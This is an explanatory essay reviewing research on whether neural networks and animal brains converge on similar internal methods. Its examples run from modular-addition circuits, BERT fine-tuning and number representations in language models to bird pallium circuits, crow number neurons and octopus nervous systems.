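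He and colleagues explain why each unit ends up with only one of these frequencies. A unit's random starting weights contain all of them in different amounts. Frequencies that start larger, and with better-matched input and output waves, grow faster until one dominates. This would explain why networks trained on the same sums use the same kind of circuit but different frequencies.

However, training doesn't always produce this result. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) gives cases, under several versions of training, in which a network with one hidden unit keeps a mixture of frequencies. The usual pattern may therefore depend on having many units.

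The circuit may also appear outside this isolated task. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a model trained on a larger arithmetic task developed a unit whose responses almost perfectly matched a wave from an earlier theoretical solution to modular addition. A match in one unit suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model uses the known circuit.

### Memorising and general circuits grow side by side

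Networks trained on only some of the sums often memorise them first. Accuracy on the other sums stays low after accuracy on the training sums reaches 100 percent, and jumps much later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the general circuit grows gradually before the jump, even though the jump looks like the sudden discovery of a new method. They divide training into memorisation, formation of the general circuit, and a cleanup phase that removes the memorised answers.

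Chughtai and colleagues tracked memorisation and the general circuit separately in a network that combined shuffles of five items. When they removed the general circuit's contribution to measure memorisation, the loss on the training data fell early in training and rose again later. When they kept only the general circuit's contribution, the loss began to fall before accuracy on new examples jumped. Stander and colleagues dispute their interpretation of the general circuit as the matrix algorithm, but the circuit's gradual growth doesn't depend on that interpretation.

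He and colleagues saw a similar sequence on their 23-hour clock, where they trained on three quarters of the sums. The network first learned sums that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, while accuracy on the test sums fell from about 5 percent to zero. Waves were already growing inside the units, although each unit still contained several frequencies. Weight decay then shrank the weaker frequencies away, and the test loss fell sharply.

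A forum post, *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, uses these findings to criticise a common picture of training, in which each algorithm occupies its own valley in the space of possible weights and a network finishes learning one before moving to another. The post argues that a network can move towards two algorithms at once, even while one determines nearly all its answers. One commenter replied that a mixture of two circuits is itself a different algorithm, so the network passes through many valleys as the mixture changes. The commenter accepted that the circuits grow gradually, but disagreed with the post about whether each circuit or the whole network should count as an algorithm.

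Training loss is a poor indicator of which method a network uses, because the loss is already close to zero while the network still relies mostly on memorized training examples.

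## Networks with equal loss and different methods

Researchers can rarely work out the whole circuit of a larger network the way they can for modular addition, so they look for new inputs on which different methods would give different answers.

### One test score, very different mistakes

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

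Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new examples of the same kind. Pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples on average. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on at most about 73 percent.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. On passive pairs such as "the student was stopped by the doctor" and "the student stopped the doctor", even the best copy was right only 4 percent of the time.

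So the copies behaved almost identically on familiar examples and very differently on unfamiliar ones. Across all the pairs that defeat the word-overlap shortcut, scores ranged from 5 to 55 percent. Even the best copy did little better than guessing, so these differences don't show that any copy had mastered syntax.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) distinguishes the copies more sharply, describing the better ones as using syntax and the worse ones as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. It also cites a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

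Small differences in ordinary test scores, by contrast, may mean very little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. For the smaller size, which McCoy and colleagues also used, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited test set, so most of the variation came from which examples happened to be in the test. For the larger size, the standard deviation was 2.24 points and would fall only to an estimated 2.08. The larger model's runs therefore differed more even after accounting for the choice of test examples, which is evidence against the idea that size alone makes networks agree.

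### Equal loss near the minimum

McCoy and colleagues compared accuracy, but two models with the same accuracy can have different losses. Liu, Xie and colleagues compared models with almost the same loss, close to the lowest possible value, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They generated training text from sources with known probabilities, including an artificial grammar, so that they would know the lowest possible loss.

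They trained models to fill in a missing word. They then froze the models and trained a linear classifier on their internal states to recover hidden facts about each sentence, such as the symbol at a given place in its grammatical tree. For the artificial grammar, where the minimum loss was 3.196, two of these tasks gave the following results:

| Model | Loss on missing words | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
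|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The second model has the same architecture as the first, but Liu and colleagues added a training goal that made its internal states less useful for other tasks. The look-up table is an imaginary model whose internal state is the list of correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst results on both tasks.

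These results are consistent with Roeder and colleagues' theorem that models with identical predictions have linearly equivalent final representations. The theorem requires identical predictions, and the two trained models' predictions were only nearly identical. It also concerns the vectors used to compute the logits, whereas the table stores probabilities.

At equal loss, larger models also scored 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points higher on tasks from the three text sources. Accuracy continued to rise with further training after the loss had levelled off.

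Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They measured it by adding up the curvature of the loss in every direction of weight space. On a third task, the ordinary model had a total curvature of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 percent, while the model trained to transfer badly had a total of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2 percent.

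Training can favour flat solutions even after the loss stops falling. No model can predict every missing word with certainty, so individual examples keep changing the weights. Liu and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, these random changes gradually move the weights towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss.

Two solutions to the same task can both have zero loss and use clearly different methods. In one example, every string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the network has to fill in one hidden bracket. It can do this by counting. If three opening and two closing brackets are visible, the hidden one must be a closing bracket. A network can also get every answer right by combining a large number of random features, which amounts to memorising the strings. The flattest solution is the one that counts, and its features also work for counting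 the surplus in unbalanced strings.

This fits what Braun and colleagues found in linear networks, where robustness to noise in the weights ruled out representations unrelated to the task. Flat solutions tolerate such noise. So networks can reach low loss by several methods, but ordinary training may still tend to produce one of them. It is uncertain how far this applies to real language models, because Liu and colleagues used simplified text and could not reach the minimum loss on real data.

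### A few distinct methods for one task

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* that training does not always lead to the same method. They trained 400 small recurrent networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives a "ready" pulse and then, 20 to 50 time steps later, a "set" pulse. It then has to wait for the same interval and produce a "go" pulse.

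Some networks used different sequences of internal states to time the two intervals. Others used the same sequence for both, and the "set" pulse just moved them to a different point in it. Both methods worked on the training intervals, but they failed differently when the "set" pulse came too late. One network that reused its sequence produced "go" before "set" arrived, while one that used separate sequences entered a loop.

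Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a diagram of its possible states and the pulses that move it between them. For each task, the 400 networks produced only a few different diagrams. Some solution types appeared in several recurrent designs, but the most common type in one design did not appear in any of the 400 networks of the simplest design.

The number of methods depends on the task. In a fourth task, where a context signal tells the network which input to add up, the networks' methods differed only in degree. Huang and colleagues later found that training recurrent networks on harder tasks made their dynamics more alike, though still far from identical.

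Language models can also learn different methods for one task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the model had to give the current order. None of the models appeared to use the obvious method of updating the order one shuffle at a time. Each used one of two other methods.

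The associative method combines neighbouring shuffles. For eight shuffles, one layer combines them into four pairs, the next combines the pairs into two groups of four, and a third combines those into the final result. Because each layer doubles the size of the groups, seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.

The parity method first works out whether the current order is even or odd. Every shuffle is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. If an odd number of the shuffles so far were odd, the current order is odd. With three objects, this rules out three of the six possible orders. The model then uses the associative method to choose among the rest.

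Li and colleagues used several tests to tell the methods apart. In one, they changed the first shuffle and then put back some of the internal states from the original sequence to see how much of the original answer returned.

| Test | Associative method | Parity method |
|---|---|---|
| Reading even or odd from the internal state with a linear classifier | Works in the last layer or not at all | Works from early layers onwards |
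| Putting back original states | The original answer returns as a whole | In some layers, it returns except for whether it is even or odd |
| Testing on longer sequences | Parity and the full order fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer than the full order |
| Looking for attention heads that focus on odd shuffles | None found | Found in early layers |

The tests gave consistent results, which makes them more convincing together than any one alone. Li and colleagues note, however, that a model could pass all of them and still work somewhat differently. The two methods also overlap, since both combine shuffles in growing groups.

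Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the methods. Pythia models mostly learned the associative method if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity method if they started from random weights.

Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned. When they first trained models to predict only whether the order was even or odd, the models went on to learn the parity method. They also took models with random weights and first trained them to predict the next item in artificial documents where some shuffles tended to occur together. These models always learned the associative method. Documents made of random shuffles did not have this effect.

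The two groups of models did not have exactly equal losses. Models with the associative method tended to learn faster, reach a lower loss and perform better on long sequences. Training to a low enough loss might therefore favour one method, but models with either method were already nearly perfect at the lengths used in training.

Even models that used the same method did not always represent the orders in the same way. In models that used the parity method on three objects, the six orders formed three pairs, each with one even and one odd order, but the pairings varied from model to model.

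### The same number patterns without the same arithmetic

Language models trained on ordinary text develop similar representations of numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which many models treat as single tokens. They looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase.

Repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system examined, including transformers, recurrent models and word vectors that predate large language models. The same periods appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

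Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could use these patterns to tell, for example, whether a number was even or what its last digit was. They scored the classifier on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They trained the following models, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text:

| Model | Even or odd | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
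| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger pattern of period 10 than the transformer, yet the classifier could not read the last digit from it. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two models represent each number from 0 to 9 by a single value:

| Model | Values for 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Values for 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
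|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 |
| Second | 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8 | 1, 1.7, 2.4, 3.1, 3.8 |

In both models, each odd number's value is exactly 1 higher than that of the even number before it, so the period-2 pattern is equally strong. In the first model, a cut at 0.5 separates even from odd perfectly. In the second, the even and odd values are interleaved, and no cut classifies more than seven of the ten numbers correctly. Fu and colleagues proved that a pattern can be arbitrarily strong while the best linear classifier does barely better than chance.

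They also altered the training text to find out where the usable structure comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn with the original frequencies, the patterns remained but the classifier did no better than chance. When they swapped numbers between passages, the transformer's last-digit score fell from 85 to 29. The frequencies of numbers in text are therefore enough to produce the patterns, but the usable structure depends on the contexts in which the numbers occur.

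The large language models that Fu and colleagues tested for usable structure share more than the superficial pattern. The classifiers were nearly perfect in these published models, which have between 124 million and 671 billion parameters. The LSTM also acquired the structure once it had residual connections, which let information skip layers.

Models that share this structure may still add in different ways. Fu and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who argue that language models add by trigonometry, as the clock circuit does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a different account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics that each apply only in certain cases. It also mentions that Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly with a rule that about 40 plus about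 50 is about 92.

The two accounts may be compatible. An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to determine the correct answer, 95. A representation that makes the last digit easy to read would suit this method as well as it suits adding angles. One model could also use both methods, or different models could use different ones. The evidence for a shared representation of numbers is therefore much stronger than for a shared method of addition.

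Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. Whether these models converged depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. In sums of numbers with up to nine digits, each token held up to three digits, so the model had to add each group of three separately and carry to the next. For example, 700 + 400 became 100 with 1 carried, which is addition modulo 1,000. Models trained with either of two optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights) developed nearly perfect structure for periods 2, 5 and 10.

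When every number and every sum fitted in one token, the models never had to carry, and their representations varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights. With one optimiser, one of two runs learned to add new pairs and the other never did. Fu and colleagues ran only two starts per optimiser, too few to show how often each outcome occurs. The comparison suggests that models develop the same number structure when the task forces them to use it, and that addition alone does not force them to.

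### Two skulls with different insides

Kumar and colleagues provide the most visible example of networks that produce the same output but work differently inside. Each of their networks draws a single picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. Each hidden unit's activity can also be displayed as a picture.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. An evolutionary program slightly altered the networks that drew the images at each generation and sometimes added new units. Over many generations, this produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered form, then gave a network with the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

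In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. A network can easily produce symmetry if one unit responds the same way to positions equally far left and right of the centre, because later units can then use one pattern for both sides. Other units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink.

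In the network trained by gradient descent, the two sides of the picture do not become symmetric until the output layer. Changing the network's weights distorts the picture without producing a recognisable new expression. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others.

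Tests for order hidden by a rotation of the internal states found none, either when viewing the states along different axes or when changing many weights at once. The results were similar for two other pictures and for networks with ordinary ReLU units.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the test case is small and unusual. Each network learns only one picture, so nothing in its training rewards a general understanding of skulls. The researchers suggest that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once, but did not try it. Modern architectures might also help.

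The comparison also provides little evidence about whether ordinary networks converge with each other, because one of the two networks came from a very different process. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and could follow any promising image, and symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The experiment shows that how a network reaches a solution can affect its internals, but it doesn't show that two networks trained by gradient descent on the same rich data would differ this much internally.

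Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large language models is weaker. In their tests, GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests it did not use one general procedure for both. GPT-4 answered both correctly, which could mean it had a single procedure or just that it had learned more special cases.

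### Image classifiers that learn in the same order

There is also strong evidence that networks with different designs converge, at least in their predictions. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations and recorded their predictions throughout training, which gave about 150,000 snapshots. The configurations included fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with different sizes, optimisers and random starting weights.

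Each snapshot consists of the probabilities that a network gives to ten classes for each of 50,000 training images. Allowing for the fact that the ten probabilities for an image must add up to one, this makes a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. For one image, the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is:

−log Σ √(pq)

The sum is over the ten classes, and Mao and colleagues averaged the result over all images. If a network gives the correct class for an image a probability of 0.81, its distance from the true answer is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, which is half its cross-entropy loss on that image.

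The snapshots lay close to a thin, curved surface in this space, though they could have been scattered widely through it. By the paper's measure, a three-dimensional map captured 76 percent of the structure in the distances between snapshots, and a 50-dimensional map captured 98 percent. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a three-dimensional map captured 84 percent.

Some of this similarity is expected, because networks usually start by giving every class about the same probability, and successful ones end near the correct labels. But they could have taken many routes between these points. On the shortest route, predictions for all images would improve at the same rate. The networks took a longer route, and Mao and colleagues suggest this is because they all learned the same easy images early and the same difficult ones late.

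A large convolutional network followed almost the same path as a small one but moved along it faster. Even networks first trained on random labels soon joined the common path. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser.

The median error on the training images was at most 1.5 percent for every architecture, but on test images it ranged from 9.6 percent for the large convolutional network to 39.7 percent for the fully connected networks. Networks with the same architecture still tended to make the same mistakes.

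All these measurements concern outputs. Two classifiers could learn the same photographs in the same order while using different features to recognise them. Mao and colleagues also examined the weights but did not find a similar shared surface. Even for a single configuration, a few dimensions could not describe the weights of networks with different random starts.

The shared path may come mainly from the data. Mao and colleagues attribute it to the structure of typical datasets and to the common starting point. A follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), uses linear networks, which are easier to analyse, to argue that the task itself has few important dimensions. On that account, networks follow similar paths because some images are easier to classify than others, which could happen even if the networks used different methods.

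## Bird and octopus brains as separate solutions

The networks compared so far started with similar units and training procedures, and often the same data. Animals allow a comparison between systems that have developed separately for far longer. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and the octopus lineage split off much earlier. If such distant relatives solve a problem the same way, the problem may have few solutions.

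### Inherited traits and traits that evolved twice

Biologists call a trait homologous when two species share it because their common ancestor had it. In convergent evolution, separate lineages develop similar traits independently, usually because they face similar problems. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim fast through water, although dolphins descend from land mammals. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently.

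A trait can be inherited at one level and convergent at another. Birds and bats inherited their forelimb bones from a four-legged ancestor that could not fly, and each group separately turned the limb into a wing. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), neuroscientist Marco Grillo compares these wings to the brain circuits of birds and mammals, which appear similar in function but develop very differently.

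Similarities between two species are independent evidence that a problem has few solutions only where they evolved separately. If both species inherited a circuit from a common ancestor, the shared circuit shows that evolution preserved it, but not that it would evolve again.

### What crows, ravens and chickadees can do

Crows count and use tools, ravens plan ahead, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*. In the article, Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains at Ruhr University Bochum, says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

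Some of these abilities have simpler explanations than others. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a box with a stone tool, then took the box away. When they later offered the tool among useless objects, the ravens mostly chose the tool and used it once the box came back. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that this apparent planning could have a simpler explanation, because a simulated learner that did not represent the future could behave similarly once the tool had gained value from its association with food.

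Number tests allow closer comparisons. Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, compared crows, macaques and humans on nearly identical tasks. The subject sees a group of dots, then a second group after a short delay, and has to respond only if the number is the same. More dots usually cover more area, so the researchers varied dot size, density and shape so that subjects could not rely on those cues. The humans saw the dots too briefly to count them.

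The Weber fraction measures precision as the smallest noticeable difference divided by the smaller number. An animal that can just tell 4 dots from 6 has a Weber fraction of 0.5, so it should also just manage to tell 20 from 30. Lower fractions mean finer discrimination:

| Task | Crows | Macaques | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots shown together, small numbers | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not compared |
| Dots shown together, 4 to 30 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
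| Dots shown one after another | 0.59 | 0.31 | Not compared |

The crows were less precise than the macaques in every comparison, though each comparison included only two crows and two macaques. Nieder acknowledges that the large gap for big numbers is partly an artefact, because the wrong options the crows were given in that test were further from the right one, so the crows did not have to be precise.

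Many animals, including fish and bees, have some ability to judge quantities. Matching any given number on demand is much rarer, and in Nieder's review only humans, monkeys, apes and some birds had done it. The basis of number sense may therefore be old or easy to evolve, while its flexible use probably arose more than once. *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow* (Kirschhock and Nieder, 2022) describes crows that also pecked as many times as a display indicated. Their brain activity before the first peck predicted whether the birds would peck too few or too many times.

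### Clusters instead of layers

In mammals, much of this kind of behaviour depends on the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. It develops from the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which all vertebrates have. Birds have a pallium but no neocortex. Most of their pallium consists of clusters of neurons, mainly in a large structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) and in the hyperpallium above it. For the first half of the twentieth century, neuroanatomists took the missing layers as a sign that birds act mostly by reflex.

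Harvey Karten changed this view in the 1960s by tracing connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds. He found a circuit in the DVR that resembled one in the neocortex. In both, one group of neurons receives sensory signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, a second group combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the pallium. He concluded that they had evolved independently.

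*A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020) strengthened the case that birds and mammals have similar wiring. Martin Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to map nerve fibres, then traced local connections with dyes. In the sensory parts of the pallium, they found column-like circuits that repeat side by side and cross the boundaries between clusters. Other fibres run at right angles to these columns and connect them to one another and to higher areas. The neocortex has a similar grid of columns and layers.

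The repeated columns are a more informative match than the three stations, because almost any system that takes in signals, combines them and acts on them has input, middle and output stages. But the columns still don't show what the neurons compute.

### How embryos build the circuits

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 tested whether birds and mammals inherited these circuits. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tracked when and where embryos produce the neurons for each station. They injected chick and gecko embryos at three stages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which labelled neurons born soon afterwards. They then compared the results with the known sequence in mice.

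| Structure | Part of the embryonic pallium | Order in which neurons form |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal | Output neurons early, integrating neurons last |
| Chick DVR | Ventral | Neurons that receive thalamic signals first |
| Chick hyperpallium | Dorsal | No clear link between birth time and station |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal | Output neurons first |
| Gecko DVR | Ventral | Neurons that receive thalamic signals first |

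The chick DVR therefore differs from the mouse neocortex both in where its neurons originate and in the order they form. The chick hyperpallium comes from the same region as the neocortex, but its neurons that form midway or late in development can settle in any of the three stations.

The gecko results fit a completely separate origin less well. The gecko's dorsal cortex follows a mammal-like order, which could mean that the common ancestor already had part of this developmental program and that birds later changed it. This evidence is tentative because Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had only two or three gecko embryos per stage and ran no statistical tests.

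They also sequenced the gene transcripts in individual early-born neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice, and grouped the neurons by gene activity. Inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, formed groups that mixed the two species. But four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which relay signals, each consisted almost entirely of cells from one species.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the second *Science* study, covers the whole pallium instead of only early-born neurons. The team analysed 91,829 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear match in mice. Excitatory neurons matched well in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but had diverged across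 most of the rest of the pallium.

Chickadees depend on the hippocampus to remember where they hid their food. In 2024, Selmaan Chettih and colleagues found that a distinct pattern of activity in a chickadee's hippocampus marks each hiding place and returns when the bird retrieves the seed. Finding similar patterns in rodents would be weak evidence of convergence, because birds and mammals inherited the hippocampus and some of its cell types from a common ancestor.

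The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), used deep learning to compare enhancers, stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. It again found that inhibitory neurons were very similar across species, while excitatory neurons varied. The closest excitatory match was between neurons in the bird's mesopallium, another part of the DVR, and those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. The other two studies found the same match, so birds and mammals probably inherited some excitatory neuron types too.

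How strongly these findings support separate origins depends on what counts as the same neuron. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit should still develop in the same place and order. Other biologists count neurons as homologous if they use the same genes, wherever in the embryo they form. Zaremba and colleagues also found that neurons in the bird's hyperpallium and nidopallium (a part of the DVR) start in different regions of the embryo but become more alike in gene activity late in development. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' assumption therefore looks less secure, because a neuron's place of origin does not always determine what it becomes.

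Most excitatory neurons, though, differ in both development and gene activity, so separate origins are the better explanation for much of the circuit. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also present a mathematical model in which randomly connected networks, grown on the chick's or the mouse's schedule, end up with similar spontaneous activity. But because its connections are random, the model cannot show whether the finished circuits process information in the same way.

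Experts still disagree. In Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches of Columbia University says Puelles was right, Güntürkün thinks the findings fit Karten's ideas better, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led one of the studies and co-led another, says both were right. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) still calls the matching of pallial regions across vertebrates a long-standing debate. As with wings, the answer may differ by level. Birds and mammals inherited a pallium, inhibitory neurons and some excitatory types, but probably evolved much of their sensory circuitry independently.

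### Neurons tuned to number

Similar wiring would matter more if the neurons also encoded information in similar ways. The best-studied case is how neurons encode number. Nieder and his colleagues recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region at the back of the crow's pallium. Ditz and Nieder (2020), in *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, describe it as a proposed equivalent of the primate prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions.

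Many neurons in this region are tuned to a particular number. A neuron tuned to four is most active when the crow sees four dots, less active for three or five, and less active still for two or six. Neurons tuned to larger numbers are less selective, and the curves of activity against number become symmetrical when plotted on a logarithmic scale, where 2 is as far from 4 as 4 is from 8. Nieder and colleagues found the same pattern in monkeys, and humans have similar neurons.

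The logarithmic scale alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many systems that estimate quantities make errors in proportion to the quantity. Crows and monkeys also resemble each other more specifically, in how neural activity changes during the task as well as in the response at any one moment. In both, one population of neurons responds to the number of dots shown together and another to the number shown one after another. During the delay, a third population holds the number regardless of how the dots appeared.

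It is still unclear whether the two brains arrive at these states in the same way. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded from an earlier stage of visual processing while two pigeons matched numbers from 1 to 5. The activity of number-selective neurons there rose or fell more or less steadily as the number increased, rather than peaking at a number in the middle of the range.

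A brain could combine such signals to make neurons that prefer particular numbers. Suppose three units respond to n dots with ReLU(n − 2), ReLU(n − 3) and ReLU(n − 4). A fourth unit that adds the first and third and subtracts twice the second gives 1 for three dots and 0 for every other whole number. For five dots, the sum is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Pigeon brains might do something like this, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether the neurons they found feed into tuned ones. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* notes that steadily rising or falling responses also occur in the parietal cortex of other animals, so both kinds of code may exist in birds and mammals.

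An artificial network can apparently reach a similar code without that step. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to recognise objects in photographs, then showed it 336 pictures of dots. Of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer, 9.6 percent had a preferred number, with response curves much like those of monkey neurons. A small network given only these units' activity was 81 percent accurate at judging whether two pictures had the same number of dots, where guessing would give 50 percent. Very few units in the last three layers had activity that rose or fell steadily with the number of dots, and removing them reduced the accuracy only to 77 percent.

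Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that this result came from testing too few pictures. Nasr and colleagues had used seven pictures for each combination of number and picture type. When Zhang and Wu used 20, only about 2 percent of the units passed as number-selective, and with 80 none did. With the original seven, 12.8 percent of units passed even in an untrained network.

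The disappearance of these units is less damaging than it sounds, because a unit can fail the test and still carry a lot of information about number. To pass, a unit's response had to vary with number but show no detectable effect of picture type, such as a fixed total dot area, and using more pictures makes even slight effects detectable. When Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to recognise numbers, about 60 percent of its units still passed with 100 pictures per combination. However, that network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent when dot sizes varied by 50 percent more than in training, though it remained accurate for up to four dots.

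The result for untrained networks is a greater problem for treating number neurons as evidence of convergence. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports such units in an image classifier after the weights in each convolutional layer were randomly shuffled. If a shuffled network has these units, they can arise without evolution or training discovering a special method for detecting numbers.

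Training may still make the code more brain-like. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that units in an untrained network mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers and responded more variably than real neurons, which covered the middle of the range more evenly. But learning to count does not guarantee an even spread. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) describes a network that learned to count by controlling a robot. In that network, 28.1 percent of units became more active as the number increased, 27.3 percent became less active and the rest showed no clear preference. More units preferred 1 or 10 than the numbers in between.

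### A nervous system spread through eight arms

Octopuses are more distantly related to mammals than birds are. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. Both groups inherited neurons from it, but any complex brain structures they share must have evolved independently.

A common octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, about two thirds of them in its arms. An arm can carry out parts of a reaching movement even after researchers cut its connection to the brain. Cassady Olson and colleagues reported in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (2025) that the nerve cord in each arm has repeated segments, and that the nerves leaving these segments form a map of the suckers. Birds and mammals don't divide control of the body in quite this way.

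In the head, two large optic lobes process signals from the eyes, and the vertical lobe supports learning. In the 1950s, Brian Boycott and J. Z. Young found that octopuses without a vertical lobe had trouble learning which objects not to attack. Flavie Bidel and colleagues mapped some of this lobe's wiring with electron microscopy in 2023. About 1.8 million incoming fibres connect to more than 20 million small neurons, and each small neuron receives input from only one fibre. The vertebrate cerebellum also spreads its input over a huge number of small neurons, but each of these typically combines about four inputs, which affects what it can compute.

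Recordings from freely moving octopuses are very recent, because an octopus has no skull to hold the equipment and can pull off anything attached to its skin. In 2023, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues placed a recorder inside the body and electrodes in and around the vertical lobe, and recorded for up to 12 hours. Some patterns of activity resembled those in mammals, while others, such as large waves repeating twice a second, had no known counterpart. The researchers could not yet link the patterns to particular behaviours, so the study does not show whether octopuses encode anything in the way crows and monkeys encode number.

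Evidence about octopus cognition is also uneven. Gutnick and colleagues showed in 2011 that octopuses could learn to guide one arm through a maze to a compartment they recognised by sight, which requires combining vision with control of the arm. In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let octopuses watch a trained octopus attack either a red or a white ball. The observers later tended to attack the same colour. They may have learned from the trained octopus's choice, or its attacks may only have drawn their attention to that ball.

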